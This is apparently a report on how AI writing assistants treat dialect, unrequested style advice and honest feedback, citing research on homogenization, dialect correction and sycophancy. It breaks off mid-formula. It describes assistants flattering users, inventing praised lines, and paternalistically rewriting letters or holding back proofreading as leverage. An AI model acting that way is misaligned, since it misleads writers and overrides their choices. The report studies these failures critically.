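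Grammar books describe the variety of English that has the most prestige, and it gained that prestige for historical reasons. *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (1974), from the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an American association of writing teachers, summarizes the history. England's regional dialects had fairly equal prestige for centuries. Then political and commercial life moved to London, printers used the London dialect, and people came to call it standard. Other dialects have rules too. In some, children learn to say "one book" and "two book", because the number already shows that the noun is plural.

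"Correct" can therefore mean that a phrase follows the rules of the writer's own variety of English or the rules a particular group of readers expects. "He never wrote nothing down" is correct in the first sense but not the second, so an assistant that calls it wrong has assumed a particular readership without saying so.

### The right to a dialect and the cost of not knowing the standard

In April 1974 the members of CCCC voted 79 to 20 to affirm students' right to "their own patterns and varieties of language". They described the claim that a dialect is unacceptable as one social group's attempt to dominate another. Their more moderate background statement acknowledged that a large public had come to rely on a shared written dialect, "edited American English", but warned that people who reject their native dialect are to some extent rejecting their culture.

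The National Council of Teachers of English, CCCC's parent organization, passed its own version, NCTE (1974), that November. The resolution also covers idiolect, one person's own form of the language, which is close to what this report means by voice.

*Should Writers Use They Own English?* (Young, 2010), the best-known defence of mixing dialects, is written in a mixture of Black English and academic prose. It answers the literary critic Stanley Fish, who wanted colleges to teach standard English because other forms leave students "vulnerable to prejudice". Young blamed the attitudes of people with power, writing that "Black English dont make it own-self oppressed".

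Young also rejected the usual compromise, in which students keep their dialect for home and write standard English at school. He preferred "code meshing", which blends dialects in a single text, and argued that everybody already does it. One of his examples is Senator Chuck Grassley, who tweeted to President Obama that "you got nerve". But Grassley was already a senator and wasn't applying for a job. Young himself wrote that some people get away with breaking the rules while others get punished. That is a good argument that the rules are unfair, but it doesn't help a job applicant whom an employer is about to punish for breaking them.

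Lisa Delpit, an American education scholar, raised this problem in 1988. In *Lisa Delpit on Power and Pedagogy*, she describes a "culture of power", the ways of talking, writing and dressing that schools and workplaces reward. Middle-class children learn its rules at home, and other children need someone to explain them. She knew a doctoral student whose writing teacher mostly had the class edit one another's papers. The student wanted "structure, the more formal language", and concluded that the teacher "was just a fool who couldn't teach". Grimm later made a similar complaint about tutors who withheld what they knew.

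Delpit wanted teachers to explain the rules of standard English and to say that those rules are arbitrary. She did not think the standard was better English. In a later book, *Delpit on Language Diversity and Learning*, she says that calling a student's language wrong suggests that something is wrong with the student's family. She also says that students without access to standard English are less likely to succeed economically. Some teachers she describes address both problems by having students compile dictionaries that set their own forms beside the standard ones.

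Young and Delpit agree that the prestige of the standard comes from power. They differ mainly over whether the reader or the writer should adapt. An assistant helping someone with a letter can't change its reader, so Delpit's advice to explain the rules fits that conversation better. But the same assistant edits letters for millions of people. If it standardizes all of them without asking, readers will see even less of any other English, and the attitudes that Young blames will probably harden.

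### Do AI edits make people write alike?

Researchers call this loss of differences between writers' texts homogenization. The largest study of it is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Its three studies cover more than 880,000 texts and combine observations of what people published with experiments in which models rewrote human texts. The two kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

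The observations cover about 318,000 stories from Reddit, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers scored the complexity of each text and calculated the monthly variance of the scores, a measure of how far texts differ from the average. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the variance trended downward in all three collections. For the stories and abstracts, but not the news articles, the estimated share of AI-written texts also helped predict later changes in variance.

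The evidence is correlational, and parts of it are weak. The abstracts were already growing more alike before ChatGPT. The prediction for Reddit used 20 months of past data at a time from a series of only 83 months, which leaves little data to test it on. Variance in the news articles dropped abruptly at ChatGPT's launch, when few reporters could have been using it, so something else may have changed at the news site.

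The experiments are better evidence of what AI rewriting does. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 of the stories and 1,000 of the abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. They report statistically significant falls in variance of 21% to 50%. Because variance is a squared measure, the spread itself shrank by about 11% to 29%. It usually shrank even when the prompt asked only for better syntax and grammar, although it grew when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts. All three models are now old, and newer ones may preserve more variety.

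The result was that writers who use short, direct sentences and writers who use elaborate ones moved toward each other. Some news summaries described this as a loss of complexity, including Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), which says that AI use continued to "reduce the complexity of language". But Sourati says in the University of Southern California's article *Is AI making everyone’s writing the same?* (2026) that "The finding isn't that writing got simpler".

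Rewriting also removed signs of who the author was. The researchers trained software to predict an author's age, gender, politics, personality, empathy or moral values from their writing. After a model rewrote the texts, the software's scores fell by an average of about six points out of 100. Even on the original texts, the software was only slightly better than guessing. For age group, it scored 35 on the originals and 26 on the rewritten texts, where guessing would score 24. Rewriting removed about 85% of the software's advantage over guessing for age, and a little over a third for gender.

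The remaining predictions leaned toward authors who were older, male, politically liberal and less empathetic. Some of this may be an artifact, because the software was trained only on unedited prose. The third study, which looked at particular words, is less convincing. For instance, it counts the link between pronouns and extraversion as lost because the correlation fell below the threshold for statistical significance, but the drop was only from 0.064 to 0.055.

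Losing these signs can sometimes help the writer. Sourati and colleagues accept that it could reduce surveillance and discrimination, and a 60-year-old applicant may be delighted with a cover letter that no longer shows her age. A rewrite can also change what readers assume about a writer's education and income. But the applicant should decide whether to hide her age, and asking for a grammar check doesn't mean she has chosen to.

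### Indian English, African American English and other varieties

Some writers have to change their writing more than others to reach the common style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned some participants to receive GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed.

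An Indian participant writing without AI described Diwali's earthen lamps and the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while another who had AI suggestions wrote of a time "filled with happiness and warmth". In another pair of essays, the one written without AI described biryani in "Malabar style", with nutmeg, raita and lemon pickle, and the one written with suggestions described biryani with "rich flavors and spices". The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas.

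The emails are the best evidence that style changed as well as content, because they didn't call for festivals or dishes. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the time when they had autocomplete suggestions. With only 118 emails, these figures are rough. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both countries. Overall, the suggestions moved Indian writing toward American writing more than the reverse, though both shifts were small. Autocomplete may also influence writing more than editing does, because it offers words before the writer has chosen any.

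In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) tested how five small open models edit emails, social media posts and news articles containing typical expressions from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, with some American texts for comparison. In their opening example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly." When asked to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 72% of the expressions of politeness and social position and 37% of the distinctive vocabulary.

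The paper also reports an overall loss of only 10%, probably because that average includes many texts with no such expressions to lose. Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" cut the average loss by 29%, but a writer who knows to ask will still lose much of what she wanted to keep.

The most detailed recent test of how models handle African American English measured what they predict will come next in a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes an audit of six open models using real tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Multiple negatives such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest preference for standard English in every model. Gemma 3 seemed to be an exception because it matched the writer's dialect 63% of the time in the main multiple-choice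 test, but it did so only 43% of the time on a separate set of examples.

The audit suggests that phrases like "never wrote nothing down" are most at risk of being corrected. It doesn't show how often an assistant would correct them, because choosing a continuation isn't the same as editing. Black users find such corrections hurtful, according to the audit's summary of *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025).

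*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared dialect with standard German in which the researchers had randomly altered about half of the words. The models were more biased against the dialect on every trait tested except friendliness, which suggests that they don't treat dialect simply as bad spelling.

An assistant can also go wrong by adding dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models could produce the main features but misjudged how often and where speakers use them. Scholars in *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) report that a request for Nigerian English tends to produce a lot of Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different variety. An assistant can safely keep dialect already on the page, but it shouldn't add more unless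 the writer asks, and the writer will then need to check it.

### What second-language writers gain from help

An assistant that left every unusual phrase alone would fail many people who write in a second language. They often want to know what a fluent writer would say, which is why those in Eckstein's survey tended to expect direction from tutors. In *What Is Writing Tutoring Now?*, DeLuca reviews Ben Rafoth's book on multilingual writers and concludes that purely nondirective tutoring favours a stereotypical native speaker. For example, reading a draft aloud helps only if the writer can hear the mistake. Rafoth wants tutors to take these writers' worries about errors seriously, even though writing centers usually leave errors until last.

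AI help also saves these writers time. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants finished each piece in about three minutes with suggestions and more than four and a half without, a reduction of 35%. The Americans saved 30%, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But the suggestions fitted the Indian participants less well. They had to accept more of them to save that time, and they changed them in slightly more of their pieces.

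Going without help is also risky, because readers may judge the writer as well as the sentence, and errors may affect how software treats the writer. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) found that errors typical of second-language writers generally made language models rely more on social stereotypes when answering questions. The effect grew with the number of errors and was largest for wrong prepositions, probably because they can change the meaning of a sentence. The tests used standard sets of questions about bias rather than real job applications, but an applicant whose letter may go through screening software still has a practical reason to get the prepositions right.

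These disadvantages justify offering corrections, but not making every change that would bring a text closer to American business prose. For example, "kindly" doesn't mislead readers the way a wrong preposition can.

### Sorting the changes in one sentence

Suppose that a property manager in Chennai asks an assistant to check the English in this invented message to a lift company:

> Kindly revert by Friday, because the lift have stopped again and my older tenants are fighting with the stairs every day.

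"The lift have stopped" is an error. Educated writers of Indian English write "has" there, as writers in London and Chicago do, and the manager wrote "tenants are" correctly a few words later. The assistant should correct it and say so.

"Kindly revert" is an ordinary, polite way to ask for a reply in Indian English, so it needs no correction. But readers elsewhere may take "revert" to mean going back to an earlier state. If the lift company is in Chennai, the assistant should leave the phrase alone without comment. If the company is in Ohio, the assistant should warn the manager and suggest "reply". "Kindly" can stay in either case, though some American readers may find it stiff.

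Most fluent writers would say "struggling with the stairs" rather than "fighting with the stairs", and the assistant can mention this in case the manager wants the usual phrase. But the original is clear, and it describes an old man on the fourth floor better. Replacing it automatically would make the message more ordinary and slightly less persuasive.

For the company in Ohio, the assistant could reply: "I changed 'have' to 'has'. In the US, 'revert' may confuse people, so you could use 'reply'. The usual phrase is 'struggling with the stairs', but yours is clear and I like it. Do you want to change either?" The manager can answer in a few words, and learns that "revert" may confuse American readers without being told that Indian English is wrong.

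An assistant can't always tell whether a form is a learner's mistake or a rule of the writer's dialect. "Two book" could be either, and consistency doesn't settle it, since learners repeat their mistakes too. The assistant shouldn't guess the writer's race or nationality to decide, but it can describe the form and ask: "You leave the *s* off plurals after numbers. Formal written English usually has it. Shall I add it throughout?" Asking once, as with contractions, also spares the writer a long run of corrections. Delpit found that when she made trainee teachers speak in an invented dialect and insisted on every rule, most of them managed a few halting words and then fell silent or gave up on the dialect. The effect is probably weaker in writing, where people have more time to think.

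The assistant should also say whether readers might misunderstand a phrase or just think less of the writer for using it. If readers won't understand "revert", she needs a different word. Thinking less of her for "never wrote nothing down", which they do understand, is prejudice, and she can decide whether to accommodate it. For the family reunion, the assistant can leave the phrase without comment. If she later wants to send the page to a magazine, it could tell her, "I kept 'never wrote nothing down' because it sounds like you. Some editors will want 'never wrote anything down', so tell me if you'd rather change it."

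## Advice on style and tone that nobody asked for

When the woman decides to send her page to a magazine, the assistant warns her how editors may react to the double negative in "never wrote nothing down", which she didn't ask about. Most writers would want that warning. Fewer would want to hear that "It doesn't work and I'm not fixing it" sounds a little abrupt, although both remarks are about how readers may take her. If the assistant mentions neither, she may get a rejection she could have avoided, but raising every such point in every draft treats her as someone who can't be trusted with her own sentences and comes close to paternalism.

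### When advice becomes paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism. By his definition, someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, by doing or omitting something, without that person's consent and because they believe it will do that person good.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to check the spelling in a complaint to his bank. The assistant quietly changes "You lied to me" to "There may have been a misunderstanding" so that the bank will be more receptive. The edit changes what he says, he didn't agree to it, and it is meant to help him, so it meets all three conditions even if the bank does then treat him better.

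The condition about reasons is hard to apply to software, because an assistant may have no motives in the ordinary sense. But the company that trained it had reasons for training it that way. The policy is paternalistic if the company softens customers' letters for the customers' sake. If it does so to protect its own reputation, the man has still lost his sentence, but the fault is different.

Dworkin's definition also covers omissions. A tutor who leaves comma errors uncorrected so that the student learns to find them is acting paternalistically, unless the student has agreed to this.

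John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never enough to justify forcing him to do anything, though preventing harm to other people can be. But he thought considerations to aid a person's judgment could be offered to him, "even obtruded on him", as long as "he himself is the final judge". By this standard, an assistant helping a man with a letter to his bank may tell him, unasked, that the bank might stop reading at "You lied to me", but it may not take the sentence out.

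Mill made one apparent exception, for someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may grab him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Soft paternalism allows interference only to make sure that a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. If he knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him, but a hard paternalist may still stop him.

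An assistant nearly always has time to warn the writer about a draft, since the writer sees its reply before sending anything. Even a soft paternalist therefore has no excuse for silently changing the complaint when a one-sentence warning would do. An assistant that sends emails on the writer's behalf could act before the writer sees a warning, but it can stop and ask before it sends.

It is harder to say whether advice alone can be paternalistic. Dworkin's first condition seems to rule it out, because a writer who hears an opinion and ignores it has lost only a few seconds. George Tsai disagreed in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), arguing that offering someone reasons can express distrust of their ability to find or weigh those reasons themselves, and can intrude on their thinking if it comes too early. For example, a best man who pastes in half a speech may not have had a chance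 to notice that it is too long. The argument is weaker for a finished letter, because its writer has already had time to think.

Advice more often becomes paternalistic because of how the assistant gives it. A second warning about "You lied to me" gives the man no new information, so it can only work by wearing him down. An assistant that moralizes, with a remark such as "Consider whether anger is how you want to be remembered", judges his character without telling him anything about the bank. Making help conditional is worse, because an assistant that will check the spelling only after he removes the accusation is using his need for help as leverage. This matters little if he can open another chatbot, but a lot if the letter is due in ten minutes. Changing the letter without telling him is the worst, because he doesn't know there is anything to disagree with.

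### What people do with advice they didn't want

Unwanted advice can also make people less willing to follow it. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, retell one of his examples. Mr Smith usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons but occasionally potters in his workshop. One Sunday Mrs Smith tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and the workshop becomes more attractive. Similarly, a writer who was about to cut a paragraph may become more reluctant to cut it when told to.

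Fitzsimons and Lehmann tested whether recommendations could cause this reaction. They showed 130 students descriptions of four granola bars. Bar C had the best taste score and a moderate number of calories. Each student then read a recommendation for or against either bar C or a plainly worse bar. The recommendation came from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from a stranger at a shopping-mall taste test.

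The stranger's opinion made little difference, but 71% of students chose bar C when the magazine recommended it, and 93% chose it when the magazine advised against it. The students who read the warning were also much less satisfied with the experience of deciding, at 4.7 out of 10 compared with 8.8. Each group had only about 16 students, so the percentages are rough.

A second experiment used 90 students and only expert recommendations. Some students expected that they might receive the bars they chose, while others expected a bar picked at random. After a warning against bar C, 95% of the first group chose it anyway, compared with 44% of the second. The warning seems to have persuaded people when their choice had no consequences and backfired when it did. A writer is in the first group's position, because the letter will go out under her name.

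In the third experiment, Fitzsimons and Lehmann gave 119 students a questionnaire with items such as "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted", and divided them into more and less reactant halves. After the magazine warned against bar C, 79% of the more reactant students chose it, but only 36% of the less reactant ones did. Across both halves, the share choosing the bar works out at about 58% whether the magazine had recommended it or warned against it, because defiance and compliance cancelled out. An assistant therefore can't assume that writers in general will resist its advice, but it also can't tell from a draft which ones will.

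Advice about granola bars is very different from advice about a eulogy. The recommendations were also unusually bad, because the magazine gave no reason and its warning contradicted the scores the students had just read. Everyone in these three experiments received advice, so the results compare the advice with its opposite, not with no advice. None of the students had asked for advice, so the results can't show how much asking matters.

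*The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* more directly examines the effect of asking for advice, using a survey about advice people had recently received and a second study of imagined situations. It separates asking for advice from being open to it. Advice went better when people were open to it, and people who received unsolicited advice rated it as less useful and were less likely to follow it. The two factors also interacted, so the harm from unsolicited advice seems to depend on whether the person would have welcomed it. Both studies rely on what people remembered or imagined doing, but they suggest that the assistant should try to judge what the writer wants to know, not only whether the writer asked.

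According to reactance theory, a message that seems to threaten a person's freedom produces a reaction, which then leads the person to resist. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports an online experiment about advice with 955 people, in which this sequence fitted the results better than the alternatives did. If this sequence is right, a helper can give the same information and meet less resistance by making it less of a threat.

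Unrequested advice on style may meet more resistance when it is phrased as an order. Zemack Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) found that advertisements that give orders, such as "Call now", provoked more reactance (resistance to being told what to do) in customers who were committed to a brand than in those who weren't. People who use one assistant every day might react the same way to its orders, though that is a guess. Short commands did help the beginners in Gascoigne's study to revise, but students in a language class expect their teacher to correct them, while someone who asked an assistant for a spelling check doesn't expect to be told "Soften your tone."

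### Tools that interrupt

Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office 97, is the best-known example of software giving unsolicited writing advice. When a user began a letter, it appeared with the message "It looks like you're writing a letter. Would you like help?" The guess was usually right, but most users didn't need to be told what they were writing. Microsoft switched Clippy off by default in 2001.

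Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, described a more careful approach in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). A program called LookOut read incoming email and could offer to put a meeting in the user's calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. It also waited longer before offering help with longer messages, to give the user time to read them.

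Programming assistants raise the same problem of timing. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers work with an AI agent that offered help unprompted and with one that waited for a request. The unprompted help made them more efficient but disrupted their work. The disruption was smaller when the agent showed what it was doing and which code it was responding to. Interruptions may well be worse for writers, who have to judge a suggestion by how it sounds, whereas programmers can usually run it to see whether it works.

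Autocomplete is the most common interruption for writers, and it can change how they write, as it did for the Indian participants in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A remark at the end of a chatbot's reply interferes much less, because the writer has already chosen her own words. An assistant built into a word processor can avoid most of the interference by waiting until she pauses or asks for a check, and by attaching each remark to the sentence it concerns.

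### The case against staying silent

So far the evidence favours keeping quiet, but a writer can't ask about a problem she hasn't noticed. Suppose the organizer of a food bank asks an assistant to shorten a thank-you letter that begins, "We were bemused by your generous gift." She is sure that "bemused" means "pleasantly amused", so she won't ask about it. If the assistant waits for a question, it won't help her with the mistakes she is least likely to catch herself.

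Saying nothing can also mislead. If a capable assistant returns the shorter letter with just "Done", she may reasonably assume it found nothing else worth mentioning. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. The rule wasn't written with word choice in mind, but an assistant that notices the mistake with "bemused" and doesn't mention it comes close to breaking that rule.

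A company that builds an assistant has to decide whether the assistant should offer unrequested advice, and the company is responsible for the result even if it chooses silence to avoid interfering with the writer. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made a similar argument in 2003 with the example of a cafeteria. The food has to go somewhere, and people eat more of whatever comes first, so the manager influences them however she arranges it. But silence and advice aren't necessarily equally intrusive, since a silent assistant takes up none of the writer's attention.

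Saying nothing also hurts some writers more than others. A chief executive has a press officer to catch "bemused", but a tenant writing to a landlord may have only the chatbot. Grimm's complaint about nondirective tutoring applies here too.

These arguments are strongest for facts the writer lacks, such as what a word means or how a particular reader is likely to take it, and much weaker for general remarks about tone. If an assistant tells a million people that their emails are "a little direct", many will soften them, and readers will come to find ordinary directness rude, making the advice correct partly because the assistant gave it so often.

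### Mention it once, then respect the decision

The "Highlight possible misalignments" section of OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. In most situations, the model should simply help with the task. If the conversation seems to be heading somewhere that conflicts with the user's broader, long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision. The Model Spec says the aim is never to persuade, and the model should not become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

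In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that the scientific consensus is otherwise but that it isn't there to persuade the user. The section is only a guideline, so a hint from the user is enough to override it. A user who writes "I know it's harsh, just fix the typos" has already told the assistant not to comment on the tone.

A section on overstepping adds that when a user asks the model to transform a text, it should make only the requested change, though in a chat it may point out other changes that are warranted. In the example, a user asks for type labels in a short program that finds the smallest number in a list. The program has a bug. It starts from zero, so it returns zero for any list of positive numbers. The model should add the labels, leave the bug in place and tell the user about it. Similarly, if the organizer has asked only for a shorter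 letter, the assistant can leave "bemused" in place and mention it to the organizer.

OpenAI's example for long-term goals fits the rule less well. A user says she is quitting tomorrow and asks for a professional resignation letter that makes clear she is tired of missing promotions. In earlier conversations, she said that saving for a home was a top priority. OpenAI wants the model to remind her of that goal and suggest other options before drafting the letter. It considers writing the letter immediately, without taking her larger ambitions into account, a violation.

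The reminder is fair, because she may have forgotten the down payment in her anger. But the model withheld the resignation letter to give her that reminder, which is a mild form of conditional help. It could have drafted the letter and added one sentence about the savings. A draft wouldn't commit her to resigning, and she would have all night to think about it.

OpenAI also tells the model to assume by default that users' long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. That assumption is reasonable when someone has a fact wrong, but read broadly, it would allow an assistant to add a grammar lesson every time someone asks for help with a routine email.

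The revision of October 2026 discusses the tension more openly. According to Newsroom America, it adds defaults on supporting human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He quotes a passage on people who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but it should not act as if the user has already made the choice it expects. According to the passage, a model that substitutes its own judgment risks "paternalism or worse".

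He also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example has the same problem until someone specifies how angry the email is, who will read it, and what the writer asked for.

### A test for speaking up

Horvitz's comparison of expected values can be adapted to remarks about a draft. Four estimates give the value of making a remark:

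- *n* is the chance that the writer hasn't noticed the problem or thought of the consequence.
- *w* is the chance that a writer who had missed it would want to know.
- *S* is the stakes, meaning how much harm the problem would do.
- *r* is the share of that harm that the writer couldn't put right later.

The assistant should speak if *n* × *w* × *S* × *r* is greater than *c*, the burden the remark puts on the writer. Burden and harm can both be measured in points, with one point equal to the bother of reading one useless sentence. A remark that is likely to hurt or insult the writer has a burden of more than one point.

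The stakes, *S*, include only effects on readers or on the writer's own aims. If the assistant would merely have phrased something differently, *S* is zero and so is the whole product. The assistant can tell a preference from a real effect by asking who would react to the passage and what that person would do. "The donor may think you found her gift confusing" identifies a reader and her likely reaction, which "This could flow better" does not.

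The numbers below are invented, and they apply to the four drafts that follow.

| Possible remark | *n* | *w* | *S* | *r* | Value | Cost | Speak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The recipient's name is misspelled | 0.95 | 0.99 | 200 | 0.9 | 169 | 1 | Yes |
| The resignation letter is angry | 0.02 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | No |
| The letter could cost the writer a reference | 0.3 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 5 | Yes |
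| One line of the letter reads as a threat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 405 | 5 | Yes |
| The poem is in lowercase | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 1 | No |
| The eulogy contains swearing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 150 | 1 | 6 | 8 | No |
| The eulogy contains swearing, and a school choir will be there | 0.3 | 0.4 | 150 | 1 | 18 | 8 | Yes |

An assistant can't estimate these chances to two decimal places, but most of the answers don't require that precision. The remark about the name would still be worth making if the assistant had overestimated its value tenfold. Even a hundredfold underestimate wouldn't make the remark about lowercase useful. The eulogy is a close call, since raising *n* from 0.1 to 0.15 would reverse the answer. Close calls matter less because, on these estimates, the wrong choice harms the writer about as much as two useless sentences would.

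A more serious objection is that the assistant has to predict what the writer would want, and OpenAI warns against turning such predictions into decisions. The test uses the prediction only to decide whether to mention something. No value, however high, justifies changing the text.

The test also applies to each remark separately, and ten remarks that all pass would still overwhelm the writer. The assistant should make only the one or two most valuable remarks.

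### A name, a resignation, a poem and a eulogy

A job applicant pastes in an advert and a cover letter and asks the assistant to tighten the second paragraph. The advert names Dr Okonkwo, but the letter begins "Dear Dr Okwonko". The applicant almost certainly hasn't noticed, would want to know, and can't correct the letter after sending it. The assistant should tighten the paragraph and add, "The advert spells the name 'Okonkwo', but your letter has 'Okwonko'." This note takes a few seconds to read. It would be paternalistic to add a lesson such as "Employers value attention to detail. In future, please make a habit of checking names before you apply."

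The resignation letter is harder. Its writer asks only for proofreading:

> I have been past over for promotion three times for people who could not do my job for a week. Friday is my last day. Good luck finding the passwords.

The writer knows her letter is angry, so telling her would be pointless and probably insulting. But she may not be thinking about the reference she will need in March. The last line is a bigger problem because her employer could read it as a threat to lock everyone out, even if she means it as a joke about how disorganized the office is. Mill's harm principle also begins to matter here, since locking her colleagues out would harm people other than herself.

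If a user asks for a proofread of an angry letter to her employer, the assistant should correct "past over" to "passed over" and leave the anger intact. It could add, "Your employer could read the line about the passwords as a threat to withhold them. The first sentence might also lose you a reference, if you'll want one." If she replies, "I know, leave it," the assistant should leave it and not raise it again when she asks about a comma. A paternalistic assistant would hold back the proofreading and say: "I can hear how hurt you are. Before I correct this, I'd encourage you to sleep on it. Here is a more professional version in the meantime." It would be guessing at her feelings, delaying the proofreading and giving her a rewrite she didn't ask for.

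The poem comes with the question "any typos?"

> my mother kept the good scissors
> in the bread bin. Nobody
> ever told me wich drawer
> i should keep mine in

Suppose a poet types a lowercase poem on a phone and asks an assistant to check it for typos. The lowercase "my" and "i" are deliberate, because the phone tries to capitalize them. The poet will already have met readers who dislike lowercase poems, so the assistant doesn't need to bring them up. It would be paternalistic to return the poem with capitals throughout and explain that they will help readers take it seriously. The capital in "Nobody" is more doubtful, because the phone may have put it there, and the assistant can mention it because the poet asked about typos. The assistant could reply, "'Wich' should be 'which'. 'Nobody' is the only word with a capital. Did you mean that?"

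Finally, a man asks for help cutting a eulogy to three minutes. It includes these lines:

> Dad called every car he ever owned a bastard, and he called me one when I passed my test. I have never seen anybody so fucking proud.

The man writing the eulogy is grieving and quoting his father. He has presumably noticed the swearing, and a remark about it could sound like a criticism of how the family talked. Without more context, the assistant should make the cuts elsewhere and not mention the language. But if the draft also thanks the children of St Anne's for singing, he may have written these lines without picturing eight-year-olds in the audience. He has only one chance to give the speech, so the assistant should mention it: "It now runs to about three minutes, and I've kept the swearing. I'm only raising it because the school choir will be there." It shouldn't remind him that a eulogy is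 supposed to honour the dead or suggest "immensely proud" as a replacement.

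## Honest criticism without flattery or harshness

Writers often ask whether their work is any good, and sometimes the answer is no. Respect for a writer's voice is no reason to avoid saying so, because she needs accurate information to decide what to do with her draft. If an assistant tells her that a weak story is ready, she will probably send it out, and she may never learn why the magazine turned it down.

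*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) retells a case in which a writer named Guinzburg gave ChatGPT a link to an article and asked for an evaluation. ChatGPT replied that "that Madonna line" and a remark about Instagram had "totally stuck with me", but neither was in the article. Guinzburg could catch the mistake only because the praise was specific, whereas general praise such as "I loved the tone" would have been just as empty and much harder to catch.

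Sycophancy in feedback means praising or agreeing in order to please, against the helper's own best judgment. A chatbot's motives and best judgment are hard to observe, so researchers instead check whether its opinion of a text changes when only the user's opinion has changed.

### The same text, liked and disliked

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known test of whether an assistant's feedback changes with what the user says about a text. They asked five assistants of the time to comment on maths solutions, 300 model-written arguments with deliberate logical errors, and 400 model-written poems. They then asked again, adding a sentence such as "I really like the poem", "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and GPT-4 judged which comment was more positive. The assistants were more positive about a text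 when the user liked it or had written it, and less positive when the user disliked it.

In one example, a user showed Claude 2 an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. When the user liked the argument, Claude 2 called it "logically sound". When the user disliked it, Claude 2 objected that sunlight does not contain a true mix of all visible wavelengths, which is false. Sycophancy can produce unfair criticism as well as flattery, and a writer who introduces a draft with "I hate this" may hear about faults the draft doesn't have.

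Assistants probably flatter partly because people reward it. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, and found that agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also preferred truthful replies, but companies that train assistants on such comparisons can accidentally reward flattery. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's published rules, and that the company blamed how it had weighted feedback signals.

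Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* and found the same problem. Excluding ties, the model's feedback became more positive 95% of the time when users said they liked the text, 80% when they said they had written it, and 2% when they said they disliked it. If these remarks made no difference, all three figures would be near 50%.

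When the test was repeated with instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the figures became 65%, 64% and 7%. The instructions removed about two-thirds of the bias toward texts the user liked, but only about a tenth of the bias against texts the user disliked. Telling a model not to flatter does much more to reduce inflated praise than to stop the model from agreeing when a writer runs down her own work. The percentages measure how often the feedback shifted, not how far, so some shifts may be small.

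Small changes in the wording of a question also affect whether an assistant agrees. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models for yes-or-no opinions on personal decisions, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. Newer models tended to resist "Luna is the better choice, right?" But 103 of the 106 agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 27 points on average. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking a neutral question raised agreement by 24 points. If the same holds for drafts, a nervous writer who asks "The ending works, maybe?" is more likely to hear yes than one who asks "The ending works, right?" The nervous writer probably needs an independent opinion more.

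These tests detect a change of opinion, but an assistant that calls every poem luminous would pass them. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, instead compared the praise in a reply with the praise that the user's contribution deserved. Their measure of excess praise is

*X* = max(0, *P* − *W*)

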